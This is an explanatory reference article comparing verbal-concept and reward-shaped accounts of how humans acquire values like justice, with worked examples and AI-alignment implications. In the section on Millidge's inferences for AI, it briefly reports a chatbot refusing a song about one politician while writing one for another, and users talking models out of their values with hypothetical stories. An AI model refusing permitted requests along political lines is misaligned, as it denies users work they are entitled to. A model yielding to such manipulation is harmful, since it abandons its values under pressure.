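# Are human values learned mainly as verbal concepts or as representations shaped by reward?

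## What the question asks

Most children grow up to care about fairness, though no sense organ detects it. They protest when they get the smaller slice of cake, and later when an election is rigged or a judge is bribed. Fairness in sharing things out is one part of justice. *No Fair!*, a paper on how children see distributions based on merit, distinguishes it from the fairness of procedures and of punishments. Justice is an abstract value, meaning something a person cares about for its own sake that has no fixed look, sound or taste. For example, an evenly cut cake and a proportionate prison sentence may both be just, though they look nothing alike.

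There are two competing accounts of how people come to care about such things. In one, people learn justice as a verbal concept and later come to associate good or bad feelings with it. A concept is a mental representation that groups situations together, and a verbal concept gets its content mainly from how other people use and explain a word. In the other account, justice is a reward-shaped representation, which means that the learner's history of reward determined from the start which situations they group together.

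The youngest children in *I Should but I Won't* (Smith, Blake and Harris, 2013) knew that they should share but seemed not yet to care enough to do it. At a Boston museum, the researchers gave four scented stickers each to 102 children aged three to eight. They asked some of the children how many stickers they should share with another child, and let others actually share. The three- and four-year-olds said on average that they should give 1.76 stickers, but those who made the real choice gave 0.50. Among seven- and eight-year-olds the averages were 2.00 and 1.71, and the gap was no longer statistically reliable. The groups were small (only eleven of the youngest made the real choice), and the children who stated the norm were not the ones who shared. Still, when the researchers asked another group of three- and four-year-olds to predict their own sharing, the average was 0.94, so the young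 children seemed to know that they would give less than they should.

Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the norm by age three and give it more weight as they get older. *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers* suggests weak control over behaviour as another possible explanation for the gap, although in the museum study self-control test scores did not explain why sharing rose with age. *Distributive fairness during the transition to adolescence* attributes the gap mainly to young children's wish to have more than others. Under all three explanations, a four-year-old can state a norm of fairness, accept that it applies to her and still keep the stickers.

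### Origin, form and force

The dispute over words and reward runs together three questions, and they can have different answers.

One question is where the content of a value comes from. For example, a child somehow learns that splitting stickers evenly and taking turns on a swing are both fair, but that splitting medicine evenly between a sick child and a healthy one perhaps is not.

Another question is what form the value takes. The child might store fairness as a word tied to other words, as a picture of two equal piles, or as something she could not put into words. Researchers who model learning from reward often use the term "state" here, and a state need not have a name. Langdon, Song and Niv (2019), in *Uncovering the ‘state’*, describe it as an internal representation that summarises the features of the surroundings and of the learner that matter for future behaviour on a task.

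The last question is what makes a value move a person to act. Many answers appeal to valence, which is how good or bad a thought or thing seems to someone at the moment. Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Normativity*, calls valence "the very substance out of which all normativity is built". Philosophers disagree about what valence is. Carruthers (2023) describes one view, evaluativism, which holds that valence represents goodness or badness as a magnitude, without concepts.

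Where a value comes from, what form it takes in the mind, and what motivates someone to act on it are separate questions. A girl could learn what fairness is from her mother's explanations, remember it as an image of equal piles, and act on it because she expects a smile. Her brother could learn from many quarrels which divisions end well, and only later learn to call them "fair". Evidence on one question is easily mistaken for an answer to another. Adults' ability to define justice in words tells us something about the form of their values but little about their origin. A strong response to injustice in the brain's reward system doesn't show that people learned what injustice is through reward.

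### Reward and learned value

In this debate, reward means a signal inside the brain that strengthens the thoughts and actions preceding it. A prize, such as a sticker, and the pleasure of getting it may both accompany reward, but neither is the reward itself. Innate circuits produce primary reward, for instance when a hungry child tastes sugar. It is less certain whether praise works the same way. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, lists social esteem with food and drink among the experiences that have an inbuilt emotional quality. If he is right, praise can produce reward without prior training. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, treat how living things come to have their reward signals as an open challenge for this kind of theory.

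The learned value of a situation is the future reward that the learner has come to expect from it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) makes the standard distinction between this expectation and the reward received at a given moment. A situation that brings no reward itself can therefore have a high learned value if it reliably leads to one that does.

Suppose that a father praises his daughter every time she shares, and that praise always brings a reward of r = 1. Write V for the learned value of sharing and a for the learning rate, which fixes how far one experience shifts the expectation. After each round the expectation changes as follows:

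V_new = V + a(r − V)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. If a = 0.1 and the girl expects nothing at first, V starts at 0, the error is 1, and V rises to 0.10. On the second round the error is 0.9 and V rises to 0.19, and on the third it rises to 0.27. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap between V and the reward, so V is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n rounds, or about 0.65 after ten. Learning slows as the girl comes to expect the praise, and it stops once she fully expects it.

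Losses count as negative rewards in the same sum. If praise is worth 1 to the girl and losing two stickers is worth −1.2, then r is −0.2, and V settles at −0.2 however often her father repeats himself. This is one possible explanation for why a child hears that sharing is good but does not share, though Smith and colleagues did not measure these quantities.

A fuller version of the rule adds the learned value of the next situation to r. If sharing now has a value of 0.65, and a friend's visit leads to sharing, then one visit raises the value of visits from 0 to 0.065, even though the visit itself earned no praise. (This ignores the usual discount for delay.) Learned value spreads backwards from the rewarded moment to whatever tends to come before it. Sotala compares this to the way fear spreads. Someone afraid of snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, then grows anxious about any occasion that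 might lead to such an invitation.

When the praise stops, the same rule lowers V from 0.65 to about 0.23 after ten unpraised rounds. People who care about fairness for its own sake do not seem to lose interest that quickly when nobody is watching, so the rule alone has difficulty explaining a concern for justice. Rigoli replies that the brain tends to turn means into ends. He points to experiments in which animals learn to associate a token with food and will then work for the token, even through actions that never lead to food. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a process of that kind can lead someone from praise to a lifelong concern for justice.

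### Learning by prediction

Predictive learning involves no reward. The learner guesses the next input, compares the guess with what arrives, and corrects whatever produced the mistake. There is an error here too, but it measures only how wrong the guess was, not whether the outcome was welcome. Over many corrections, the learner builds a world model, an internal picture of how things are and what follows from what.

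The verbal account depends on how this kind of learning works in language. A child who hears "You had two turns and he had none, that's not…" can begin to guess the next word. "Fair" and "right" both fit, but "purple" doesn't. When two words fit the same gaps, the child should guess the same words around them, so correcting wrong guesses shifts the two words' representations in the same direction.

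A child could learn that "just" is close in meaning to "fair" from the words that occur near each, before anyone had praised or scolded her over either. In an invented example, she hears "fair" six times near "cheated", five times near "turns" and never near "paint". For "just", in its moral sense, the counts are three, two and zero, and for "purple" they are zero, one and seven. The similarity of two words can be measured by treating each set of counts as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between the arrows, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common. The cosine is 0.99 for "fair" and "just", and 0.09 for "fair" and "purple". A learner that predicts words does not literally keep a tally, but it arrives at a broadly similar arrangement.

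The two accounts do not cover every possibility, because people learn to predict behaviour as well as words. A child learns to anticipate what people do when someone grabs the last biscuit, for example, and a representation formed from such scenes would be neither verbal nor shaped by reward.

Ordinary upbringing makes learning from words and learning from reward hard to separate. Telling a child "Well done, that was fair" shows the child how people use the word "fair" and, if praise works as Rigoli supposes, also rewards the child.

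### A formula for the dispute

One line of algebra shows where the accounts part:

V(x) = w · f(x)

Here x is a situation, f(x) is the learner's representation of it as a list of numbers, and w is a list of weights that turn the representation into a judgment of good or bad. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

Suppose a child has four stickers, and f(x) describes each way of dividing them with two numbers, how even the division is and what fraction of her stickers she gives up. An even split is then (1, 0.5) and keeping everything is (0, 0). With weights of 0.2 on evenness and −1 on loss, the even split scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and keeping everything scores 0, so she keeps her stickers. If the weight on evenness rises to 0.8, the even split scores 0.3 and she shares, although her understanding of an even split hasn't changed. This is close to how Smith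 and colleagues describe the difference between the youngest and oldest children in their study.

On the verbal account, language and prediction form f, and reward sets only w. On a strong reward account, reward also forms f, and the child has evenness as a feature to weigh because situations with that feature led to similar rewards. Sotala holds a view of this kind, in which human values are concepts that abstract over situations where a person has received reward.

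The difference shows when people use the same word for pleasant and unpleasant situations. Adults call it fair when two children get equal pudding, and also when a child who hit her brother gets none. The child enjoys the first and dislikes the second. If talk forms f, the two situations should lie close together in her mind, under "fair", whatever she feels about them. If reward forms f, they should start out far apart, and something else has to bring them together.

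Watching what people choose will often not be enough to decide between the accounts, because different combinations of f and w can produce the same V. For example, doubling every number in f and halving every weight in w leaves V unchanged, as do more complicated offsetting changes. We therefore need evidence about f itself. It might come from which situations a person treats as alike when she has nothing to gain, or from how she handles a case she has never met.

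The formula is a simplification made for this reference, and neither camp is committed to it. It treats w as fixed by past reward, but weights can shift with the state of the body. Sotala cites work on rats that normally dislike an intensely salty taste but want it when they are short of salt, even before they have tried it in that state. The formula also puts everything on one scale of good and bad, but Walasek and Brown (2023) reject any such universal scale. They argue that people can compare options only with reference to some more specific value, which may depend on their goals or current state.

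The brain also doesn't appear to keep w and f in separate places. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024), in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, review two neighbouring regions low in the frontal lobes that help link situations to their reward significance. Both regions encode value intertwined with the state of the task and the properties of outcomes. Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, objects to the same split on philosophical grounds. She argues that a person's values lie partly in how they divide up the possibilities, and not only in explicit estimates of reward. If she is right, f always reflects some values before w is applied, even when f comes entirely from talk.

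### What authors mean by "value"

Some of the disagreement is about the word "value". In everyday speech, and in much of moral psychology, a value is a professed ideal, something a person would name and defend if asked. In that sense the four-year-olds in the museum valued fairness. Other authors count any influence on a decision as a value. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a theory of this kind, in which values are influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. The wish to keep scented stickers is then also a value, and at four it is usually stronger than fairness. In reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory behind the update rule above, value is expected reward, so a number such as 0.65 is a value whether or not the child endorses anything.

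These senses of "value" overlap in practice. Rigoli describes "ultimate values" as abstract rules or goals that hold across contexts and give a life its purpose. These sound like professed ideals, but he also holds that they drive behaviour and that the brain selects them for the rewarding experiences they bring. In slides on what reward corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx warns that "basic value" differs from value in the reinforcement-learning sense, which is the long-term expectation of basic value.

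How "value" is defined can decide the answer in advance. Someone who uses the word for professed ideals will naturally think values come from talk, since people profess ideals in words. If the word means expected reward, then reward sets values by definition. To hold an abstract value, as defined at the outset, a person must care about something like justice for its own sake, not just recite the norm or expect praise for following it.

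## The case that values are verbal concepts

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, set out the verbal account in detail in a 2023 post on the computational anatomy of human values. He argues that values such as justice are mainly linguistic concepts, which people pick up from their culture by predictive learning and which acquire good or bad valence afterwards. He sketches how the brain might work, drawing partly on established neuroscience and partly on an analogy with language models, and argues that such a brain would end up with values as untidy as ours. He reports no experiments on people or brains. He calls the post speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects", though he believes its core.

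In the discussion under the post, a reader objected that some people do pursue one overarching goal. The reader's own was "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. Millidge took this as support for his view. No innate circuit responds to such a thing, and no sense organ detects it. The reader knew it only as an abstract verbal idea and cared about it even while admitting that it might contain contradictions and unknown parts.

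This is a good example of words supplying the content of a value. It is weaker evidence about fairness, whose norms children can state at age three, and it does not explain why this reader came to care.

### How talk becomes a concept

Millidge gives the largest role to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he thinks learns by prediction. Its sensory regions compress sights and sounds into representations that help predict what comes next. Its language regions do the same with speech, in his view much like a large language model (a program that learns by predicting the next piece of text). He mentions studies in which the brain's representations of language resembled those of such models, which he finds unsurprising because both learn by prediction from roughly similar material. These representations and the person's memories of their own past make up the world model.

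The resemblance is some evidence that people learn language partly by prediction. The claim that they also learn their values this way rests on an argument about what a child hears.

Value concepts are useful for predicting people. A girl who knows that her aunt is honest can guess what the aunt will do with a lost wallet. Millidge calls such concepts natural abstractions, meaning categories that a good predictor tends to form because they summarise so much. He puts more weight on how much people talk about right and wrong, often to judge someone, and on parents' deliberate teaching of particular values. To predict what people say, a child has to anticipate who will call what unfair. She ends up with fairly well-defined concepts that mostly match those of her peers. Like other people, she ignores some speakers and gives extra weight to those she feels close to.

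At this stage the concept's only valence comes from its statistical association with other concepts that have valence. Reward then attaches valence to the existing concept. In the formula V(x) = w · f(x), prediction has built f and reward only has to set w. Millidge thinks this is easy, because people already use value words close to "good" and "right", which have strong positive valence. Adults also praise children for being honest and scold them for lying.

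He makes a related point about AI models that seems to apply to children too. A learner who receives a reward has to work out what earned it. A boy whose neighbour smiles when he returns a lost glove might attribute the smile to the glove, the walk or the neighbour's good mood. If he already has a concept of honesty and the neighbour says "how honest of you", he has much less to work out.

Reward also builds habits of thought in the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and self-control. Millidge thinks these habits are the part of a value that reliably produces action. For example, some ideologies train people to judge an act by the virtue of those involved, and others by who holds power over whom. Such a habit can outlast the belief behind it, so someone who has given up an ideology may keep sorting people by its categories.

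### Acting on "should"

Millidge argues that hunger, pain and similar drives do not settle most decisions for people in rich countries, which leaves room for verbal concepts to matter. Food, water and shelter produce strong primary rewards when they are at stake, but once people have them, primary reward becomes sparse and leaves most choices open. People then ask what they should do rather than what they need to do, and the answer depends on what their culture has linked to the word "should".

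Millidge thinks people answer this question mostly by conditioning their world model, which means fixing one part of a situation and letting the model fill in the rest. They could instead simulate each option step by step, but he considers that slow and difficult for a brain.

Suppose a cashier gives a woman too much change. In an invented example, her world model predicts that 40 per cent of people would return it. People would describe returning it as "what one should do" with probability 0.95, and keeping it with probability 0.05. If she fixes the thought "I do what I should", the model's prediction becomes:

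P(return | should) = (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.93

This calculation includes other people's behaviour but no reward. If only 5 per cent of people would return the money, the result is 0.5. A woman surrounded by cheats would then be much less likely to act honestly, even if everyone around her agreed on what honesty requires. Millidge does include copying others among the ways values come to guide behaviour.

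The calculation doesn't explain why she asks what she should do rather than what she can get away with. In Millidge's account, the prefrontal cortex learns through reward which questions to put to the world model, somewhat as a separate program might learn to write good prompts for a language model.

Millidge also describes a way for the cortex to influence its own training. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries reward and reward prediction errors through the brain. The regions that release it receive signals from the cortex as well as from innate detectors deep in the brain. This lets the cortex override an innate response that misfires, which is why people fear a snake but not a photograph of one. Millidge proposes that the cortex can use the same route to create "pseudo-primary rewards", which train the brain much as sugar would but depend on abstract concepts. A girl who judges that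 she has shared fairly could then receive reward from the judgment itself, even if nobody saw her do it.

If he is right, this would help with the problem that praise eventually stops. In the earlier example, the learned value of sharing fell from 0.65 to about 0.23 after ten unpraised rounds. If the girl's own judgment supplies a reward of 0.5 each time, the same rule lowers the value only to about 0.55, and never below 0.5.

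However, the snake photograph is weak evidence for this. In that example, the cortex damps an innate response, but creating a lasting reward for justice would require much more. Millidge gives no measurement of how strong such signals are.

Steve Byrnes and beren also disagree about what to call these verbal values. In a comment collected in *All of beren's Comments + Replies*, beren describes people as having essentially two value functions, one of which sits in the cortex and works with language. Byrnes, whose own theory starts from innate reward, replied that he would call the language-based one the person's learned concept of a value function and keep "actual value function" for the other. He thought they otherwise agreed. But in Byrnes's terms, a person's verbal judgment that justice is good is a belief about value, and something else has to make it motivating.

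The claim about sparse reward has a testable consequence. Millidge says cultural roles are powerful while people are comfortable but start to collapse once they endanger basic needs. People who starve themselves for a cause are hard for him to explain, unless pseudo-primary rewards can grow strong enough to outweigh hunger.

### How valence spreads

Millidge supposes that a person's estimate of reward varies smoothly across their world model, so concepts with similar representations get similar scores. The person would then not need a separate reward for every concept. If talk moved a concept's representation closer to that of something they already like, they would come to like the concept more.

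In an invented example, a voter represents each policy with two numbers. The first is how strongly she associates it with things people praise, and the second is how much it has to do with money. Her past rewards have set the weights at w = (1, 0), so only the first number affects how good a policy seems to her. A land tax starts at (0.2, 0.9):

V = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.2

Fair pay is at (0.8, 0.7), so its value is 0.8. During a long campaign the voter keeps hearing about the land tax and fair pay in the same breath. Each phrase now helps her to predict the other, so predictive learning brings their representations together. If the land tax moves halfway towards fair pay, it ends up at (0.5, 0.8):

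V = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.5

The value of the land tax to the voter has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 entirely because f changed. Her weights stayed the same, and she received no reward and learned nothing about what the tax would do.

For simplicity, only the land tax moved here, but in practice both concepts would probably shift. If fair pay moves a sixth of the way towards the land tax's starting point, its value drops from 0.8 to 0.7. The same process can therefore damage a popular cause by associating it with an unpopular one.

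Experience can correct the voter's opinion, but Millidge expects this to be slow. Suppose the tax is introduced and brings her a reward of only 0.2 each year. A standard learning rule changes each weight by a × (r − V) × the matching number in f. With a = 0.1, the first year's error is −0.3, and the weights become (0.985, −0.024). The value of the land tax falls from 0.50 to about 0.47. At that rate, losing half of its gain from the campaign would take about eight years. If fair pay has stayed where it was, its value also drops in the first year, from 0.80 to 0.77, because the voter uses the same weights for both.

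Millidge thinks almost all propaganda works this way, along with a worrying share of ordinary argument. Mindless repetition of a slogan can be enough, though approval from other people strengthens the effect. He considers the weakness unavoidable in any learner that keeps updating its world model by prediction and rarely gets direct reward for the things it has to judge. He isn't sure it is a mistake, since nobody can assess every policy from first principles and adopting the opinions of one's group may often be sensible.

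### What the account explains

Millidge contrasts his account with the idea that people maximise a utility function, a single consistent measure of how good each outcome is. He lists several features of human values that fit badly with that idea and says his account explains them.

People's values contradict one another and change with the situation. Millidge expects this, because nothing in the brain forces the concepts or their valences to be consistent, and a culture passes on conflicting ideals. He sees no more reason to expect a tidy definition of "justice" than of "chair". He at first concluded that philosophers who look for one coherent moral system are bound to fail. Byrnes objected that there is only no reason to expect them to succeed. Millidge accepted the correction but still thinks success is very unlikely.

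However, a theory based on reward can also explain why people hold contradictory values, so the contradictions do not favour the verbal theory. By Millidge's own description, learning from primary reward also leaves people with separately learned behaviours that may not agree. He attributes the gap between the values people profess and what they do to temptation, old habits and inconsistent valences, and a reward theory can appeal to all of these too.

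Conversion is better evidence for Millidge's account. People sometimes change their values, even dramatically, after a conversation, a book or a move to another culture. In his account, new information rearranges f, and the same weights then produce new judgements. A man who reads about the intelligence of pigs may come to represent them as more like dogs and object to eating them, without needing a reward for refusing bacon. Someone who thinks that reward builds values from the start has to show that the reading itself supplied a reward, perhaps the approval of an imagined audience. But Millidge also allows that long-lasting rewards or punishments can change values by changing the weights, so not every conversion supports his account.

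Millidge uses valence spreading to explain why someone's view on one political issue often predicts their view on another that has no logical connection with it. On his account, if people who hold the first view constantly mention the two together, a listener who likes the first will come to like the second. A simpler explanation, based on reward, is that a group approves of its members for holding each of its opinions. The two explanations make different predictions about a listener who often hears the views paired but has nobody to please. Millidge expects her opinion to shift anyway, but it should stay the same if approval is the only cause.

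### What "linguistic" means

Byrnes questioned whether words matter as such, and saw no reason to privilege them over concepts that have no words. Many words have more than one meaning, and people can easily value one meaning and not another. For example, we admire discrimination in a wine taster and condemn it in an employer. Byrnes added that some people struggle to put their values into words, and that inner speech plays a larger part in some people's minds than in others'.

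Millidge agreed about literal words, but by "linguistic" he had meant "abstract high-level cortical representations". He thinks these mostly align with language and are heavily shaped by it. He also thinks one of the main reasons for humanity's success is that language lets people compress complicated states of mind and share them with others.

This reply weakens Millidge's position considerably, because a representation can be abstract, high-level and cortical without depending on words. A child could form one by watching quarrels and learning what people do when someone grabs the last biscuit. Someone who holds that reward shapes values could also accept that they are abstract representations in the cortex, so Millidge's claim about the form of values no longer distinguishes his view from his opponents'.

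His claim about where value concepts come from still stands, but as a matter of degree. He still holds that they form mainly through prediction, that most of the material comes from culture, and that people receive much of their culture through talk. His thesis is then that people's abstract values are mostly verbal concepts, learned mainly from talk. This could be true of some values, such as justice, but not of others, such as loyalty.

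Valence spreading also still works, since it needs only a world model that changes with what a person hears or sees. Elsewhere in the discussion, Millidge said the key point of his post was that reinforcement learning operates on the representations of a world model built by prediction. He thinks this is why people can want justice as well as sugar. This explanation would work equally well for a creature without speech if its world model were rich enough.

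#### Status and the body

Jan Kulveit doubts that innate drives stop operating once people have eaten. Evolution selects for reproduction as well as survival, so people probably have an active drive for social status, and older bodily systems keep supplying reward throughout life. Byrnes similarly puts impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry.

Millidge accepted that status brings primary reward. But he argued that people pursue it by living up to whatever those around them admire, so the same drive can lead to very different conduct. To adapt his point, a monk and a bond trader may want respect equally, but what earns it depends on the concepts people use in the monastery or on the trading floor.

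The reply defends Millidge's claim that culture supplies the content of values, but not his claim that primary reward is sparse, because anyone who lives among other people can regularly gain or lose their respect. The more often people receive primary reward, the less often they have to fall back on asking what they should do. Answering another commenter, Millidge said that innate reward significantly shapes adult values, that the matter is a continuum, and that he had stressed language and society because he thought people underrated them.

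Byrnes gave an example from his own life, in which social drives and the situations he had been in led him to think it good to act with integrity. He now feels some motivation to do so even when he knows that nobody will catch him if he doesn't, though the motivation isn't always enough. By his description, he came to care about integrity for its own sake through reward, and he doesn't mention words, though they may have helped.

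Kulveit also had the impression that verbal values sometimes take over a deeper drive. For example, someone who already feels compassion hears an argument about what caring really requires, and their compassion then motivates them to do whatever the argument recommends. Millidge agreed that this happens but thought it wasn't necessarily bad, since any motivation towards an external goal has to draw on something already inside the person.

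In his comment, Kulveit quoted his earlier essay, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, which compares the conscious, talking part of the mind to a rider on an elephant. If the rider largely keeps track of society's rules, the values we learn by listening to the rider may belong more to society than to the whole person. Millidge thinks values work much like this. He holds that they come from a very long process of social construction, influenced by innate drives and the need to keep large groups together. If so, reward may have shaped a culture's idea of justice over many generations, even if each child learns the idea mainly by prediction.

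#### Whether reward steers the world model

Kulveit also objected that the world model isn't neutral, because reward steers what it learns. Millidge replied that the model learns mostly by prediction and is therefore somewhat independent of any particular goal. He conceded that goals affect what people do and attend to, and therefore what the model can learn from.

Charlie Steiner thought that this concession mattered more than Millidge allowed. He suggested that much of what evolution built into people takes the form of attention. For example, week-old babies stare at faces before they have any practical use for them, because a detailed model of other people will be valuable later. He added that a lopsided world model can guide behaviour by itself, since a person who can picture some options much better than others may never think of the rest.

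Millidge answered that innate biases mainly speed up learning, and that a purely predictive learner would discover faces without them. Another commenter raised people's apparently innate tendency to look for norms and punish those who break them. Millidge accepted that innate circuits draw attention to norms and norm-breaking, but stressed that many of the norms themselves are learned.

Reward could affect a child's concepts in two ways. It could determine what data she learns from, by leading her to watch quarrels over toys and ignore quarrels over parking, while prediction still determines how she groups what she has seen. Or it could change the grouping itself, so that she represents two situations with identical descriptions very differently because one of them led to reward. Only the second produces a reward-shaped representation in the full sense, and Millidge concedes only the first.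 But the two may be hard to distinguish if reward has enough influence over what she observes, since a child who never watches a certain kind of quarrel will have no concept for it.

### What Millidge infers for AI

Millidge wrote the post with AI in mind. If people learn value concepts by predicting what their culture says, then an AI that learns by predicting human writing should form similar concepts. He expected this to be the easiest part of making AI share human values, and to improve as models grow. He was least certain about the separate problem of getting a system to act on those concepts. He also worried about whether the concepts would stay reliable under strong pressure from the system itself or from someone trying to manipulate it.

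Millidge drew his evidence from chatbots in early 2023. ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but refuse to write one about Donald Trump. Millidge doubted that its trainers had ever graded such songs, and guessed that the model had generalized approval and disapproval along a broad political dimension, much as people do. He could not check this because the training data were confidential. He also noted that users could sometimes talk these models out of their apparent values with elaborate hypothetical stories.

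Byrnes was open to the idea that linguistic concepts are enough to point a language model at the right things, even though he rejected a special role for words in people. He expected later systems to depend more heavily on reinforcement learning, which would make innate reward more useful to study. Another commenter doubted that anyone should build an AI to acquire values the way a child does. Millidge largely agreed, and said he considers humans far from aligned enough.

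## The case that values are shaped by reward

Byrnes traced his own concern for integrity to social drives and to the situations he had been in. Several theories offer similar explanations for values in general, describing how a brain that finds a few things rewarding from birth, such as sugar or a smiling face, could come to care about justice. They differ on how much of a value comes from reward, and on what maintains the value once the original reward has stopped.

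### Values as summaries of past reward

Sotala wanted a definition of human values because he was thinking about AI systems that would learn them. Economists usually treat a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and produces a choice. This is convenient, but it leaves out the reasons behind the preference, so it doesn't help much when the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. The new rule seems reasonable because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible, but no one could have worked that out from a list of their past preferences.

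Sotala's alternative defines values as concepts that abstract over rewarded situations, and holds that people come to value these concepts and situations for their own sake. No two situations are identical, so anyone who learns from reward has to treat some of them as the same. Sotala expects people to group situations by how they relate to reward. Suppose an action in one situation brings a reward, and four other situations each lead to that situation in a single step. The learner should then form one concept for the four, and that concept should be closer to the rewarding situation than to situations many steps away.

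In a hypothetical example, a boy finds nothing more rewarding than joining in a game. He meets a child waiting for the swing, a quarrel over a ball, a newcomer standing by the fence and a friend looking for her lost marbles. These situations look nothing alike, but in each of them a fair offer usually gets him into a game. On this account, he would learn to represent them as one kind of situation, perhaps before anyone told him they were all chances to be fair. In the formula V(x) = w · f(x), reward would have added a feature to f as well as setting its weight. Sotala points to a game-playing computer network that grouped game positions in a similar way without any language to learn from.

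Sotala suggests that the brain uses emotions to determine which situations to treat as alike. According to appraisal theories, an emotion follows from an evaluation of what has happened, so events that look different can produce the same one. People feel sad when a first love ends and when they lose a treasured possession, because both are losses. Sotala also suggests that evolution made some emotions rewarding and others punishing. He cites Marinier and Laird (2008), who gave a simple artificial agent emotions of this kind. It learned faster than an ordinary agent because it received frequent feedback on its progress, while the other had to wait until it reached its goal.

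This theory is a promising account of how people learn to value justice, since anger at being wronged could explain why they see both a stolen ball and a rigged election as unjust. But people have to recognise the rigged election as a wrong before it can make them angry, and recognising it already takes much of the understanding that the theory is supposed to explain.

The other part of the proposal is that feelings at least partly store the learned value of a concept. If thinking of honesty feels good, that feeling is the brain's estimate of the reward honesty will bring. Benthin and colleagues (1995), whom Sotala cites, found that high-school students' feelings about mental images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in them. Peters and Slovic (1996) found that Americans' feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it, independently of their general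 worldview. But Millidge would also expect feelings to predict choices, and neither study shows that reward produced the feelings.

Feeling can't fully explain values either, because wanting and liking depend on separate brain processes. A person can crave something without enjoying it. Sotala focuses on liking because he thinks a liked activity is closer to what people truly value than a compulsion is, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

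Sotala also distinguishes intrinsic values, which survive when the original source of reward disappears, from instrumental values, which don't. A pupil who becomes punctual to please a teacher might stay punctual for life or give it up in the holidays. We can't predict from the definition which will happen, and for a value like justice, whether it lasts is the crucial question. He concedes that his framework is too unspecific to yield new predictions and that he had not yet considered the neuroscience in depth. He also says it doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse.

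### Shard theory and the juice pouch

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published their shard theory of human values in 2022. They assume that most of the brain's circuits start out with largely random local wiring and get their content from experience. They also assume that the brain learns both by prediction and by reinforcement, with innate circuits producing the reward.

The assumption about reinforcement has the strongest support from neuroscience. There is good evidence that dopamine signals carry reward prediction errors and that these drive learning, although researchers disagree about the details. Many neuroscientists also think the cortex learns by prediction, but the evidence that it generally learns this way is less direct. The assumption of random wiring is the most disputed, partly because many traits and attitudes are heritable. One author later said that the rest of the analysis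 doesn't strictly need this assumption, but that without it he would start to wonder what besides learning shapes people's values.

If each child's concept of justice forms in an unpredictable place in the brain, the genome can't specify a circuit that detects when the child is thinking about justice and rewards her for it. Innate circuits have to work with cruder signals, such as taste.

To show how a value could grow from such a signal, Pope and Turner imagine a circuit that produces reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby picks up a pouch of apple juice and sips from it. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the sip, a process called credit assignment. After a few repetitions, she reaches almost by reflex for any juice pouch she sees. She can't yet do anything about juice that is out of sight.

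Meanwhile, predictive learning gives her a rough world model, which can represent a pouch behind her. One day she happens to turn round, sees the pouch and grabs it. The reward strengthens her tendency to turn round when she believes there is juice behind her, so her habit starts to depend on what she believes as well as what she sees. As her model improves, she learns to predict the results of her movements and combine several into a plan.

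Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle of learned tendencies a shard. When something reminds a child of juice, her juice shard "bids" for plans she expects to end in drinking juice. Other shards, perhaps one for being near friendly adults, bid for other plans. The brain of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, works somewhat like this. Regions for fleeing, mating and clinging to rocks send signals of different strengths to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest one control the muscles. However, competition between a fish's basic actions is only weak evidence that human ideals compete this way.

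This story explains why the child comes to want juice and not reward itself. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the sip, and those were about juice. She wasn't thinking about her reward circuit, so no thought about it became stronger. As an adult she may learn that an electrode in her brain could stimulate the sugar circuit directly. But she would expect to drink less juice afterwards, so her juice shard weighs against the operation. In the same way, a woman whose concern for justice began with praise could refuse a pill that would make her feel praised forever, because her concern is about justice.

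A friend's smile can lead a person to value friendship, much as sugar can lead them to value juice. In CHAI's example, the smile produces reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke.

Pope and Turner use a similar history to explain why altruism is stronger face to face. Most people would ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount of money to save a child in another country. They suggest that an innate circuit may respond to smiling faces, so an adult who helps a lost child find her parents gets reward when the child smiles. Such events mostly happen in person. A shard is most active in situations like the ones that formed it, so seeing a child in danger has a stronger effect than knowing that a child elsewhere is in danger.

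Applied to justice, the theory predicts that people will usually be more troubled by seeing a colleague cheated than by an unfair tax rule. That seems right, but an innate reaction to the sight of distress would produce the same pattern without any history of reward. The theory also has to account for people who devote their lives to strangers they will never meet. Other shards, such as one for living up to a principle, can explain this, but that explanation requires an account of which rewards built them.

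#### How far it differs from the verbal account

Shard theory is closer to Millidge's view than it first appears, because it also includes a world model that learns by prediction. On both views, a child can form a concept of justice because it helps her predict what people will do and say. The two views differ partly in what they call a value. Millidge uses the word for the concept itself, once it has acquired good or bad valence, while Pope and Turner use it for the learned tendencies through which the concept influences decisions. Millidge's account also includes these tendencies, as habits of thought.

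A man might be able to explain what justice requires and feel warmly about it, but never let it affect what he does. Millidge, Pope and Turner would agree about what is in his head, but Millidge could say that he has the value and lacks the habits, while Pope and Turner would have to say that he has a concept of justice but hardly any justice shard.

The theories differ on whether reward or the concept usually comes first. In shard theory's example, the baby reaches for juice before she has much of a concept of it, and the concept later extends a tendency that reward has already created. In Millidge's account, a concept of justice normally forms first and reward attaches to it. Shard theory still doesn't require reward to set the boundaries of the concept, whereas Sotala proposes that it does.

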